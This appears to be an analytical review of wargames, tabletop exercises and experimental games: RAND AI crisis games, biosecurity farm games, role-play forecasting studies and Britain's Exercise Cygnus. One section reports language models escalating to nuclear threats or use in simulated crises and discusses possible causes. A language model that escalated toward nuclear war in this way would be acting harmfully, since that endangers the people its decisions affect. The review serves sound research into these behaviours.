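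The players in the economic games came from the United States, Europe and Asia, and included business and civil-society leaders, former officials and policy experts. In nearly every game, they warned that AI could put people out of work faster than retraining or unemployment systems could cope. They also saw that adopting AI quickly to keep up with China could worsen unrest at home, but that slowing down could weaken the country economically and politically. The players in Two Moonshots had less reason to consider this conflict. Because the economic briefing drew attention to workers and the Two Moonshots briefing to a foreign rival, a group that seems eager to race in one game might be more hesitant in another.

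*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes similar games in Germany, the Netherlands and France. Each put 15 to 20 senior officials in the role of cabinet members facing a crisis involving AI. These officials are much closer than students to the people who would advise a government, though their choices in a two-hour exercise may still differ from those they would make at work.

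### Getting at individual judgement

RAND's reports mostly describe what groups discussed, so it is difficult to know what individual players thought. If a former deputy secretary says that the attack came from China and nobody objects, the others may agree with her or may not want to contradict her. A statement that players in all four games raised a concern could mean that everybody shared it or that one person in each game did. For the economic games, RAND used an internal AI tool to combine the notes and had people review the result. This makes common themes across 26 games easier to find, but it can't recover opinions that nobody voiced.

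Girven hopes the games will show how the quality of decisions changes as technology moves faster. That would require a way to tell good decisions from bad ones, and nobody knows the right response to a rogue AI. Researchers can still study how players handle evidence. In Robot Insurgency, for example, players could privately write down who they think carried out the attack, how sure they are and what they would do, then do so again after a second briefing reveals that it was an AI. A player who had been sure that China was responsible and still wanted to move against China after that briefing would need to explain why.

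Smith and colleagues at RAND suggest rerunning Robot Insurgency with some of the capabilities that players lacked, such as a way to identify the attacker quickly. If players still couldn't agree on what to do, not knowing the attacker's identity was less of an obstacle than they had thought.

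## What do biosecurity games and exercises show about participants' judgement?

Researchers who use games about farm pests and diseases already routinely rerun a scenario with one thing changed, as Smith and colleagues suggest. They pay participants according to performance, vary the information or the risk, and record who buys protection. Nearly all exercises about engineered viruses are discussions, so they produce records of what participants say. The evidence about how officials would handle a biological attack is therefore weaker than the evidence about how students protect simulated pigs from disease.

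### Fifty pig farms

In *Decision-making in livestock biosecurity practices amidst environmental and social uncertainty* (2019), Merrill, Koliba and colleagues had 110 people, mostly students, each manage a simulated pig farm. Each player saw a map of 50 farms, with their own near the middle. A computer ran the other 49. An airborne disease could spread between farms, more easily between those close together.

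Each round covered February to December. Every month, the player could buy one step of protection or do nothing. The first step, a disease management plan, cut the chance of infection by 10 per cent. Adding cleaning and disinfection increased the reduction to 40 per cent, and making people shower on their way in and out increased it to 90 per cent. Each step cost 10,000 game dollars. A healthy herd earned 35,000, and an infection usually wiped out more than 30,000 of that. Players knew that each step made their pigs safer, but not by how much.

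Merrill and colleagues varied how much players knew about neighbouring farms. A map showed disease status for all, some or none of the neighbours, and protection levels for all, some or none. Everyone played all nine combinations twice, once with mostly well-protected neighbours and once with mostly poorly protected ones, in random order, so differences between cautious and careless people can't explain the results.

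The researchers scored players on how much protection they bought and how early, as a share of the maximum possible. Compared with no information, a full map of the disease raised this score by about 5 percentage points, while a partial map lowered it by about 2 points. A full map of the neighbours' protection lowered it by about 5 points. The researchers concluded that people protect more when they know more about disease, but this holds only for the full disease map.

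Players differed considerably in how they responded to information. When they could see all the disease, 38 per cent of players protected their farms clearly more and about 20 per cent clearly less. When they could see all their neighbours' protection, 7 per cent protected clearly more and 43 per cent clearly less.

Merrill and colleagues suspect that players who couldn't see the disease optimistically assumed their neighbours' pigs were healthy. Free-riding may not fully explain the other result. A farm is safer when its neighbours protect theirs, but players also spent less when the map showed that their neighbours had hardly any protection. They may have concluded that nobody else bothered. The game recorded what players bought but not why, so its data can't show which explanation is right.

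Spending more on protection also did not necessarily show better judgement, because a player who wanted to make as much money as possible should have bought none. Without protection, a player would have caught the disease in about 31 per cent of rounds and lost about 31,200 each time, an expected loss of about 9,700 a round. Full protection cost 30,000. Even if infection were otherwise certain, cutting the risk by 90 per cent would save only about 28,100 on average. The cheaper steps were even worse value.

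Buying nothing for all 18 rounds would have earned a player about $38 on average at the study's exchange rate. Players took home an average of $18.20, which includes 61 people who did so badly that they got the guaranteed minimum of $15. Elsewhere the paper gives infection rates of 75 per cent with well-protected neighbours and 15 per cent with poorly protected ones, but these figures look swapped. At their average of 45 per cent, buying nothing would still have earned about $31.

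These players spent far too much on protection given the game's payoffs, and there is no sign that they learned to spend less. If anything, their spending rose slightly as they played. They may have misjudged how well the protection worked, or done what they thought a responsible farmer would do. Merrill and colleagues acknowledge that real infections are much rarer and much more costly, so the amounts are a poor guide to what a farmer would pay. The differences between conditions are more reliable. Even so, a change of 5 points is weak support for the researchers' advice against actively encouraging farmers to share details of their protection.

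### Four apple growers

The pig farmers' neighbours were software and couldn't make promises. In *The biosecurity collective-risk social dilemma*, Hurlstone, McKie and colleagues had 96 people at the University of Western Australia play with one another in groups of four, playing apple growers threatened by fruit fly.

Each season, a grower earns $25, pays $5 in production costs and decides whether to spend another $10 on protection. If the flies reach any orchard, they spread to all four and everyone loses the $25.

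| | No outbreak | Outbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Protect | $10 | –$15 |
| Don't protect | $20 | –$5 |

Each unprotected grower had a 10 per cent chance of letting in the flies in the low-risk version and 20 per cent in the high-risk version. The players knew the resulting odds.

| Growers who protect | Chance of an outbreak, low risk | Chance of an outbreak, high risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 34% | 59% |
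| 1 | 27% | 49% |
| 2 | 19% | 36% |
| 3 | 10% | 20% |
| 4 | 0% | 0% |

Suppose a grower in the high-risk version expects two of her three neighbours to protect their orchards. If she protects hers too, the chance of an outbreak is 20 per cent, and she makes an average of 0.8 × $10 − 0.2 × $15, or $5. If she doesn't, the chance is 36 per cent, and she makes an average of 0.64 × $20 − 0.36 × $5, or $11, which is $6 more.

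A grower does at least $5 better by not protecting, whatever her neighbours do. But if none of the four growers protects, each can expect only about $5.24, compared with $10 if they all do. At low risk, the individual's interest doesn't conflict with the group's, because each grower expects $11.40 if nobody protects and $10 if everybody does.

Each group played 15 rounds at each level of risk. Half the groups could chat online for two minutes before the first, sixth and eleventh rounds. After every round, every player saw who had chosen protection, with players identified by made-up names. Players took home a tenth of their winnings plus $5.

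Many players chose to protect in this game, although people who care only about their own winnings should never do so. Players protected more when the risk was high and when they could chat, and chatting made a bigger difference at high risk. Groups that chatted had fewer outbreaks, and their members' combined earnings were about $7 higher per round. At high risk, players protected less as the rounds went on, but the benefit of chatting grew.

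Hurlstone and colleagues treated each group's 30 rounds as separate observations, although what a group does in one round affects the next. Each condition had only 12 groups, so the results are less certain than the statistics make them look.

The chats also show where the players' reasoning went wrong. Many groups agreed to take turns, with two growers protecting in one round and the other two in the next. This is fair, but at high risk it earns each grower an average of only $6 a round, hardly more than if nobody protected. Rotating so that three growers protect each round earns $7.50. The fourth grower to protect makes the biggest difference, because that removes the last 20 per cent of the risk, but under these agreements all four never protected in the same round. Hurlstone and colleagues say that players had most trouble understanding that staying free of pests depends on everyone's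 actions together, which may be why they overrated taking turns.

Most players kept their promises. In Intelligence Rising, by contrast, somebody usually cheated on a treaty, but its players could cheat in secret, which the apple growers couldn't do. Players who had chatted also trusted their groupmates more, and the researchers think this is partly why chatting worked. But they measured trust after the game, so players may have trusted their groupmates because they had kept their promises.

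Players most often said they had protected, or not, because they were trying to avoid losing money. But players who disliked losses more, as measured by a separate set of lotteries and a question about themselves, didn't protect more. People's explanations of their decisions may therefore be a poor guide to how they made them, and discussion exercises rely almost entirely on what people say.

### Asking experts how ready they feel

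In June 2021, during the COVID-19 pandemic, Israel held a tabletop exercise with eight experts who had helped manage the response. Their fields included epidemiology, vaccines, nursing and risk communication (Muhsen, Cohen and colleagues, 2024, *Review of Israel's action and response during the COVID-19 pandemic*).

The experts had already filled in a questionnaire about the response and discussed it for two hours. They then worked through two scenarios online over a week, each at their own pace and in their own role. The first was set three months ahead, in September 2021. The government had lifted all restrictions, vaccination had stalled at 61 per cent, a more infectious strain was making vaccinated people seriously ill, and wildfires were hampering the response. In the second, set in December 2023, a more dangerous variant arrived during a bad flu season. Existing vaccines were only 20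 per cent effective against it, and much of the public refused to accept another lockdown.

After each scenario, the experts said what they felt most and least prepared for, what they could do now to respond better, and whether the scenario brought to mind any others to plan for.

Participants saw Israel's fast vaccination campaign, and the data it had shared with other countries, as strengths. They worried about running short of epidemiologists and intensive care if a new variant coincided with fires, floods or flu. They also doubted that they could overcome public indifference or win the trust of minority communities.

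The experts wrote their answers separately, so nobody could simply agree with a senior colleague. But the organisers had built the scenarios from worries the experts raised in the first discussion, including new strains, vaccine hesitancy and natural disasters. The experts were therefore partly repeating themselves when they later named these as the gaps. They were also judging a response they had helped to run.

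An organiser can only tell whether participants' confidence that they are prepared is justified by comparing it with something else. The September scenario offered a good opportunity for this, because each expert could have predicted how many people over 60 would have had a booster by the end of the month and given a range they were 90 per cent sure of. Three months later, the organisers would have known whose ranges were too narrow to include the actual number.

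### Discussing engineered threats

The best-known biosecurity exercises, such as Dark Winter, Clade X and Event 201, were also discussions, and so are the recent ones about AI. *Safeguarding Against Global Catastrophe* (Severance, O'Prey et al., 2025) describes an exercise that the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American security nonprofit, ran with the Munich Security Conference in February 2025. Fourteen senior people from government, industry and research discussed a scenario in which an extremist group poses as a biotechnology start-up and uses AI tools to engineer a virus that kills 60 million people.

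One finding was that such an attack is plausible enough to justify acting soon. This is evidence of what these experts believe. They included two people from a company that makes DNA to order and the head of a German military microbiology institute. Another finding was that existing security arrangements aren't equipped for the threat, but the participants didn't raise that problem unprompted, because the lack of safeguards was on the agenda for the first discussion. The report's four authors made the recommendations.

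*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten RAND exercises with 119 participants. In the scenario, an AI-generated virus escapes by accident and causes a pandemic, while governments and other groups race to get similar weapons. Participants' top request was better biological surveillance and early warning, which almost anyone would want after hearing this scenario.

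Their disagreements are more revealing. Their advice depended on whether they thought AI merely adds to existing biological threats or changes them completely, and whether they preferred to restrict AI models or target particular groups. Players in Two Moonshots were divided in a similar way. Other meetings go straight to recommendations. RAND's *Building Resilience Against Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Biological Threats* reports on a May 2026 workshop where 15 experts turned a list of safeguards into implementation plans. The plans may be good, but they aren't evidence of how these experts would make decisions in an outbreak.

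The questions organisers ask can also shape participants' answers. *Vignette Trends Analysis and Learnings (VITAL) for Key SABRE Operational Themes* (Thomas, Caminschi and colleagues, 2023) reports on an Australian event where more than 200 people discussed three scenarios. In one, soldiers fall ill after helping with a flood. Observers noted that participants talked a great deal about technology and little about people. But facilitators had asked them which "new and emerging technologies" could detect the threat, and 83 per cent of attendees came from universities or industry. The other two scenarios involved an engineered wheat fungus and a natural cattle disease. Comparing these two can't show how people respond to malice, because the organism, the victims and the story also differed.

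Discussion exercises can borrow some methods from experiments. *Exploring integrated advice and avian influenza knowledge gaps* describes two Dutch exercises about bird flu in 2024. Experts discussed the outbreak in single-discipline groups in the morning and in mixed groups in the afternoon. An organiser can compare the advice from the two kinds of group, but the afternoon's advice may differ partly because the experts have had longer to think. Having half the experts start in mixed groups would solve this.

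| What researchers want to know | What an experimental game can show | What a discussion exercise can show |
|---|---|---|
| Willingness to pay for protection | What players give up at the game's prices | Which measures people recommend, usually without having to pay for them |
| Response to uncertainty | Whether choices change when the information does | What people want to find out, and which assumptions their advice depends on |
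| Reliance on others | Whether players free-ride, and whether they keep promises | Whose help people expect, and whom they distrust |
| Confidence | How good players' predictions are, if the researchers ask for any | How ready people feel |

### When somebody chooses the target

An attacker, unlike fruit flies, might look for the orchard with the weakest defences, which changes the apple growers' problem. Suppose an attacker strikes in 59 per cent of seasons, always finds an unprotected orchard if there is one, and can't get past protection. The risk then stays at 59 per cent until all four growers protect their orchards, when it drops to zero.

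A grower whose three neighbours all protect should now join them, because she can expect $10 instead of about $5.25. If even one neighbour is unprotected, protecting would waste her money. In the original high-risk game, protecting always cost her money but also always made the group safer. Against this attacker, her best choice depends on whether she can be sure that all her neighbours will protect. Promises would probably matter even more than they did in the experiment, and taking turns would be useless.

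In the pig game, showing players how much protection everyone had made them spend slightly less. If there were an attacker, the same information could also help them choose which farm to strike.

RAND (2026) argues that cutting off access to materials and information may stop a lone attacker, but that a well-funded group can work around such barriers and may be easier to deter by raising the cost of an attack or the chance of getting caught. Players in farm games never have to decide how much to spend on finding a culprit, because a virus that spreads naturally can't be deterred. Participants in another NTI exercise did face that decision, and they disagreed over whether to put attention and resources into finding the perpetrators to deter future attacks.

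People may also be worse at judging how likely an attack is. The apple growers knew the exact odds and the pig farmers had 18 rounds to learn roughly what they were, but people get no such practice with engineered pandemics. The games' findings about behaviour after a disease has appeared may apply better to attacks. Players protected their farms more when a neighbour's pigs fell ill, and people might well do the same whether or not somebody had released the disease on purpose.

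Secrecy makes judgements about deliberate attacks harder to check. For *Improving governance in the age of synthetic biology*, a panel of experts assessed several biological weapons scenarios in 2024. The researchers withheld the results because publishing them might help an attacker. Withholding them was probably right, but it means outsiders can't tell whether the experts judged well.

A game about choosing whom to protect doesn't require such secrets. Researchers could rerun the apple game with a fifth player who picks which orchard to attack and earns money by causing outbreaks. Half the groups would face this player and half would face ordinary fruit flies, with the same chance of an outbreak when nobody protects. If the groups facing an attacker protected more, or stopped taking turns, that would be direct evidence of how people respond to an enemy.

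## Do people decide in a game as they would in a real crisis?

Sometimes they do, though most of the evidence comes from small disputes. In 1999 the New Zealand government broke up what was left of its state electricity generator. Executives at Contact Energy, a private competitor, played the managers of the new companies in a series of simulations to find out how those companies would trade. The executives ignored the results because they were so unlike their own beliefs about the market. Contact suffered for this, and its head of electricity trading later admitted that the exercise had "already foretold the future".

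Green (2002) tells this story in *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations*. People may remember it only because the forecast came true, so he then tested the method.

### Acting out disputes that had already ended

Green, a forecasting researcher in New Zealand, collected real conflicts, most of them disguised, and wrote or borrowed a short description of each. Everyone got the same description and list of possible decisions. Some people, mostly students, picked the decision they thought most likely. Game theorists, who use mathematics to study how rivals choose, did the same using their expertise. Other students each took a role, put on a name badge, met the other characters and bargained, usually for an hour or less. The group's decision counted as its forecast.

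This first study covered six conflicts. The 933 role-players produced 158 forecasts and were right 64 per cent of the time. The 21 game theorists were right 37 per cent of the time and the unaided judges 28 per cent. Random guessing would have been right 27 per cent of the time. Many of the role-play results came from Armstrong's earlier experiments.

Green (2005), in *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts*, added three conflicts, dropped one and pooled the results. The table gives the percentage of correct forecasts.

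| Conflict | Chance | Unaided judgement | Game theorists | Role-playing groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch artists want money from their government | 17 | 5 | 6 | 29 |
| American football players and team owners argue over revenue | 25 | 13 | 29 | 60 |
| An appliance maker wants to sell through supermarkets | 33 | 15 | 23 | 75 |
| One American telephone company tries to buy another | 25 | 29 | 0 | 40 |
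| Steel managers decide whether to buy new plants | 33 | 35 | 22 | 59 |
| An employee disputes her pay band | 25 | 35 | 43 | 60 |
| Iraq and Syria prepare for war over the Euphrates | 33 | 51 | 75 | 90 |
| Nurses and managers argue over pay | 33 | 64 | 50 | 82 |
| **Average** | **28** | **31** | **31** | **62** |

The averages cover 354 unaided forecasts, 101 forecasts by game theorists and 105 by role-playing groups. Role-players were more accurate than the game theorists on all eight conflicts, which would happen about once in 256 tries if the two methods were equally good. Before giving talks on the subject, Green and Armstrong asked 77 academics, students, police educators and others how accurate each method would be. The median guess was higher for game theorists, at 50 per cent, than for role-players, at 40 per cent.

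Acting out a conflict seems to predict people's decisions better than only imagining their points of view. In *Role thinking*, Green and Armstrong (2009) asked people to imagine themselves as each party in nine conflicts and predict the decisions, without acting anything out. They were right about a third of the time, hardly better than chance. Groups that acted out the roles were right 60 per cent of the time. The benefit apparently comes from dealing with another person who refuses, makes a counter-offer or loses their temper.

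### Arguments over the tests

Several commentators on the first study suggested that Green had picked conflicts that didn't suit game theory. He chose the three new conflicts to resemble cases that game theorists had written about. The game theorists scored 39 per cent on these, up from 26 per cent on the old ones, but the role-players scored 63 per cent on the new ones.

Researchers might also choose a dispute because its outcome was surprising, which would put people relying on common sense at a disadvantage. Armstrong (2002), in *Assessing game theory, role playing, and unaided judgment*, split the six original conflicts into the three that unaided judges found easiest and the three they found hardest. In both groups, role-play produced about half as many errors as unaided judgment. This shows no sign of the bias, although the check is rough because each group had only three conflicts.

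I am less comfortable with the treatment of the dropped conflict, in which students played the board of a drug company whose interests clashed with its customers', but nobody played the customers. Game theorists predicted the decision correctly 84 per cent of the time and role-players 76 per cent. Armstrong excluded the conflict because the two sides never interact, and Green later did the same. The reason is sound, but Armstrong gave it after seeing the results, and the exclusion lowers the game theorists' average in the first study from 37 to 28 per cent. Role-players were much more accurate on average with or without this conflict.

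Green also knew how some of the disputes had ended when he ran the sessions, so he could have influenced the role-players without meaning to. On the general concern that researchers' expectations affect participants, Armstrong cites evidence that participants care more about looking good than about pleasing the experimenter. That may be true of the game theorists, who had agreed to let Green publish their names, but it doesn't rule out unintended influence. The written materials can't have revealed the outcomes, because the unaided judges read them too.

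The list of options is a bigger problem for anyone who wants to apply these results to a crisis. Green acknowledges that in six of the eight conflicts, somebody drew up the list after the dispute was over. A real cabinet doesn't get a list that is certain to include what will happen. Role-players did well on the two exceptions, the nurses and the footballers, but two cases are limited evidence.

Armstrong was not a neutral judge. Four of the six original conflicts came from his own experiments, and he had told Green in advance that the journal would accept the paper if Green answered the reviewers reasonably. Replying to the commentators in *Embroiled in a conflict*, Green (2002) said it would be valuable for supporters of game theory to repeat the work. Three years later, he could still find no comparable tests except his own and Armstrong's.

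There is reasonable evidence that people decide in a game as they would in a real dispute. Groups of students can often reproduce what the real parties did when there were only a few parties, with clear interests and a short list of possible outcomes. Of the eight disputes, only the one over the Euphrates looks much like an international crisis, and game theorists also predicted that one well. None of the eight involved a technology that nobody had seen before.

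### Low stakes and little time

The student playing Iraq's president doesn't risk losing a real war. Green paid some of his role-players 25 New Zealand dollars, with no bonus for being right. Armstrong cites a review of ten studies that found little evidence that paying people improves their forecasts. However, a role-player is trying to get what her character wants rather than make an accurate forecast, and a small payment won't make her fear for her job or for anyone's life.

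It is hard to say how the lack of real casualties affects a player's decisions. She may order an attack that a real president would refuse. But fear can also lead people to take drastic action, and a calm player may overlook that. Researchers who compare games with crises would have to measure the effect separately for each kind of decision.

A shortage of time seems to change what players do. Most of Green's students settled the nurses' dispute in 45 to 60 minutes. Two groups with relevant experience, including union negotiators and professional mediators, were still bargaining when he stopped them after an hour and a half. The students may have settled sooner because they were more willing to compromise or because they wanted to leave.

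Natalia Zwarts and Ondrej Palicka of RAND Europe describe an even quicker case in The Conversation. Their players had to choose strict, moderate or minimal regulation for AI tools in health care, such as software that transcribes doctors' appointments, and typically agreed within minutes. Real regulators would first hear from hospitals, companies and patients, some of whom would object. A two-hour game is less misleading about decisions that officials must also make quickly in reality, such as how to respond to a warning of an incoming missile.

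### Playing somebody else

People also read the same facts differently depending on their role. In a 1961 experiment that Green describes, Cyert, March and Starbuck gave everyone the same numbers but told some they were cost analysts and others they were sales analysts. The two groups made different forecasts, and later researchers got similar results. In the experiment by Babcock and colleagues, people assigned to opposite sides of a lawsuit disagreed about what a fair judgement would be.

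This bias can make a game more realistic. If real sales analysts interpret the numbers in their own favour, a student who does the same will predict their behaviour better than a neutral observer would. But an organiser can't easily use one session both to predict what a chief executive would do and to find out how sensible the player is.

The bias also has to be the right one, which depends heavily on the briefing. Green could check his briefings with people involved in the real disputes. The three people at the centre of the pay-band dispute commented on his drafts, and the nurses' chief negotiator thought his account of their dispute fair. The designer of a game set in 2032 can't check the briefing for the head of an AI company this way, because the events haven't happened yet.

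Novices have to fill in whatever the role sheet leaves out. Someone who has never met a president may copy one from the news or a film, who may be bolder, stupider or more eloquent than the real one. This matters less when the situation limits the choices. For example, a union negotiator wants more money for nurses, whoever plays her. In one session of the steel dispute, Green cast "natural leaders" as chairman and gave the financial roles to people who were good with numbers. Five of the eight groups cast this way got the answer right, as did five of the nine groups that weren't.

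That is too few groups to be conclusive, but it fits the idea that the dispute mattered more than the actors. A president facing an AI emergency has far more freedom, so the player's idea of the president probably matters more. Players of Intelligence Rising couldn't agree on how a Republican would behave.

### Do experts play differently from students?

Few researchers have put experts and students in the same roles and compared them. The closest case is again the nurses' dispute. Neither of the experienced groups reached an agreement, but when Green asked what would have happened if they had continued, both picked the real outcome. If he counted both as correct, as he seems to have done, then 16 of the 20 student groups were also right. Two expert groups are too few to show whether experts are better, but their results suggest that experts may reach the same outcome in a very different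 way, or take much longer to reach it.

Studies more often compare experts and novices who only make predictions. In the role-thinking study, 27 naval postgraduates, whom Green and Armstrong counted as experts, were right 31 per cent of the time, and 103 second-year students were right 33 per cent of the time. Game theorists with at least five years' experience did no better than those with less.

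Experts' confidence may not be a good guide to whether they are right. *Don't Trust Experts' Forecasts, O.R. Study Says*, from innovations report, describes a study in which experts were right in 28 per cent of the 68 forecasts they were confident about and 41 per cent of the 35 they were unsure about. With so few forecasts, the difference could easily be due to chance, but it gives no reason to trust confident forecasts more.

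These results support Armstrong's view that expertise adds little to predictions of this kind. They don't show that a student can stand in for a minister in an open-ended exercise. Green's participants had a list of decisions to choose from, so they didn't need to know what decisions were possible. In an open-ended game about an AI attack, somebody has to know what the president can legally order, how long the order takes to carry out and whom to call. I expect experts and students to differ most when they need this kind of knowledge.

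A good test would give ten groups of officials and ten groups of students the same crisis, first without a list of options and then with one. If the officials and students differed only when they had no list, the officials' advantage would be knowing what they could do.

### What 4 games can show, and 26

Repeating a game can show how often an outcome occurs under the same rules, but a handful of runs gives only a rough estimate.

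Suppose something has a probability *p* of happening in any one game. The chance that it never happens in *n* independent games is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the largest *p* that is still reasonably compatible with never seeing the event, set this equal to 5 per cent and solve:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

If no group proposes surrender in four games, we can say with 95 per cent confidence only that groups would propose it in at most 53 per cent of such games. If the true figure were any higher, four games without such a proposal would happen less than 5 per cent of the time.

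| Games, none with the event | It could still occur in up to |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 4 | 53% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 26 | 11% |
| 43 | 7% |
| 100 | 3% |

RAND ran its Robot Insurgency scenario four times, and some of its other collections cover 26 games. An outcome that never appeared in 26 games could still occur in one game in nine, which is a large risk to leave out of a plan if the outcome is a catastrophe. By the same arithmetic, if all four groups want to attack the AI, the true share of groups that would want to could be as low as 47 per cent.

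The formula assumes that the games are independent, and they rarely are. Three facilitators ran the 43 games of Intelligence Rising that Gruetzemacher and colleagues analysed. If the facilitator's beliefs entirely decided whether something happened, those 43 games would count as only three observations, and the upper limit would rise from 7 to 63 per cent. The true limit is presumably somewhere in between. A shared scenario is a worse problem in one respect, because adding facilitators doesn't help. If the briefing never mentions that the president can call the company's chief executive, a hundred groups may all fail to think of it.

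Running more games makes the most common answer more reliable only if groups tend to be right. Green used the most common decision in each of his eight conflicts as his prediction, and got seven right. The exception was the Dutch artists' protest, where the government gave in but only 4 of 14 groups chose that outcome. More groups of the same kind would probably have made him surer of the wrong answer. The role-plays were still useful, because 13 of the 14 groups chose the real decision or something close to it.

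The less common endings of a role-play also deserve attention. Armstrong recalls a negotiation over royalties between a publisher and the society that owned a journal. Unaided judges gave a 12 per cent chance that the contract would be cancelled, while the estimate from role-play was 42 per cent. The contract was cancelled. Anyone who had planned only for the most likely result would have been unprepared, but a 42 per cent chance is high enough to justify preparing for it.

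Repeated play is best for measuring the effect of a change, such as an extra day to decide, if a researcher randomly gives it to half the groups. Researchers would still need evidence from outside the game, such as the real outcomes that Green used, to find out whether the extra day would matter in a real crisis in Washington.

### When the players are language models

Software can play hundreds of games in a few hours, which seems to solve the problem of small samples. *AI Arms and Influence*, published by Kenneth Payne of King's College London in February 2026, studies language models in simulated nuclear crises. Tech Newsday's *AI war games show high rates of nuclear escalation* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games against each other. They chose moves from a ladder of options that included diplomatic protest, surrender and full nuclear war.

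According to Tech Newsday, at least one side deployed a tactical nuclear weapon, a type meant for the battlefield, in 95 per cent of the games. But King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) gives the same figure for games in which the models threatened nuclear strikes. Anyone quoting the figure should check whether it counts threats or explosions.

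The dispute is about why the models escalate. Jacquelyn Schneider of Stanford University, who has run similar games, told Politico that the AI is "always playing Curtis LeMay", an American general famous for his aggressive views on nuclear weapons. The Decoder reports that she and her team suspect the cause is the training data, because writing about international conflict focuses on escalation. *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) gives a similar explanation.

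A reply in War on the Rocks proposes that the game's objectives are to blame. Its authors had models play Red and Blue, two nuclear powers with an old border dispute. In the first version, each side set its own agenda, and they avoided war, though with some nuclear demonstrations. In the second, Red had new tactical nuclear weapons, and the two sides again avoided war. In the third, the authors told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and the models started using nuclear weapons.

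This result is striking, but the researchers ran each version only a few times and say they can't distinguish between the two explanations. If "a few" means three, the results don't rule out nuclear war in up to 63 per cent of games under either of the peaceful versions. Their games also differed from Payne's in at least two ways. Unlike theirs, his models had specified goals and chose moves from a menu instead of writing their own. The researchers don't know which difference mattered.

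Both explanations could be partly right. In an earlier simulation that Stanford HAI describes, five models all escalated to some extent. The most aggressive and unpredictable model was the only one not trained with human feedback to behave as people want. All five played the same kind of game, so the game's design can't easily explain why one was worse. The test with Red and Blue suggests that a new objective can also change how the same kind of player behaves.

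Running one model a thousand times won't settle the question, because every run has the same biases. The reply compares this to weighing a steak a hundred times with the butcher's thumb on the scale, which gives a very precise wrong answer. It suggests varying the models, their makers and their instructions, and checking the results against something outside the model. *Human vs. Machine* does some of this by comparing 107 national security experts with language models in a fictional crisis between the United States and China, and reports that the two behave differently. But the experts were also playing a game, so even a model that copied them perfectly would only show how experts behave in games.

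Repeating a game with new people averages out some of the players' individual quirks, but not the effect of an objective printed on everyone's role sheet. Intelligence Rising gives its teams victory conditions, and its players usually race. To test whether the conditions cause the racing, an organiser could give them to half the groups and tell the other half only who they are and what they control. If the second half raced much less, the role sheet would explain much of the racing. If they raced just as much, the players would more likely have brought the objective with them or found it in the technology tree.

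## Have exercises improved real preparedness?

Exercises have sometimes improved real preparedness, though usually in small ways. The best-documented national exercises found serious weaknesses, but most of the repairs stalled. Each problem needs someone responsible for it who has the money and authority to fix it, and that person or agency has to change a plan, a law or a stockpile before the emergency comes. Either step can fail, even after a well-run exercise.

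### Exercise Cygnus and its 22 lessons

Britain's Exercise Cygnus lasted three days in October 2016. More than 950 people took part, from government departments, the health service, prisons and local emergency partnerships, according to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 report*. They faced the seventh week of an imagined flu pandemic that would affect up to half the population and cause 200,000 to 400,000 extra deaths. The exercise centred on four simulated meetings of COBR, the government's crisis committee.

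The exercise report concluded that Britain's plans, policies and capability were "currently not sufficient" for a severe pandemic and set out 22 detailed lessons. For example, hospitals planned to free beds by moving patients into social care, which would then need extra support. Some participants relied on what they remembered of the mild 2009 swine flu pandemic instead of the written plans.

In February 2017, a ministerial committee discussed pandemic flu, and the prime minister, Theresa May, noted that it was the greatest risk the country faced. Nobody at the meeting mentioned the exercise's main conclusion. Even so, the committee made some good decisions. It agreed to consider asking people in non-essential jobs to stay at home, to plan for pandemics with different characteristics, and to study more radical ways of controlling transmission. It also asked for a Pandemic Flu Readiness Board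 to do the follow-up work, but the board's first work plan, two months later, included none of the three ideas.

The board was now responsible for acting on the lessons, but it had too little money and staff. In August 2017, the civil servant in charge of emergency planning warned of "a lack of resource committed to the programme". The board had promised to finish by early 2018, but in April 2018 two ministers gave it another year. The ministerial committee did not meet after February 2017. The board itself did not meet between November 2018 and November 2019, when officials were busy preparing for the UK to leave the European Union without a deal. Matt Hancock, who became health secretary in July 2018, told the Inquiry he had found it reassuring that there was a structure to deal with the problem.

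By June 2020, several months into the real pandemic, 14 of the 22 lessons were still incomplete. A government table released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) matches the lessons to policy and planning work by boards and departments. A minister reading a table like this could easily assume that the work listed had solved the problems.

Former ministers defended the preparations for leaving the EU. Oliver Dowden said they had made the country "match fit" for COVID-19, because the government had recruited about 15,000 extra staff whom it could move to pandemic work. The government had also built up stocks of critical medicines and learned more about its supply chains. These benefits were real, but they don't excuse the delay to the Cygnus work, which was already behind schedule before the preparations took priority.

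Cygnus did lead to some useful work. Officials drafted an emergency bill, which became a basis for the Coronavirus Act that Parliament passed within a week in March 2020. They also made some progress on managing large numbers of deaths. The bill may have been finished because it needed only a few lawyers and officials, whereas expanding social care takes years and a great deal of money.

### Would finishing the work have been enough?

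The Inquiry concludes that Britain would have been "far better prepared" if it had acted on the lessons of its past exercises. This is probably true, but the lessons of Cygnus alone would have left large gaps. The exercise began in week seven of its fictional pandemic, so participants could not practise stopping the virus early. Before 2020, no British exercise had rehearsed mass testing, mass contact tracing or a lockdown. Only 8 of the 42 local emergency partnerships took part in Cygnus, although local staff would have had to carry out much of the response.

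LBC's *Covid-19 testing failures left government ‘effectively blind’ during pandemic, inquiry finds* summarises a later Inquiry report on testing. Scientists had an effective test by mid-January 2020, but for several months Britain had no widespread system for testing, tracing or isolating people. The report calls the country "woefully ill-prepared" to do this. It says that Singapore, Australia and Germany were better prepared and had markedly lower death rates in the first six months. That fits the Inquiry's argument, though those countries also differed from Britain in other ways that affect death rates.

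Exercise Alice, an earlier and much smaller exercise held in February 2016, had come closer to the right problem because it dealt with MERS, a deadly disease caused by a coronavirus. The imagined outbreak in England started with three patients and grew to 50 confirmed cases with 650 possible contacts. Participants discussed South Korea's MERS outbreak the year before, when the authorities had quarantined about 17,000 people. They also discussed whether Britain could use hotels for isolation.

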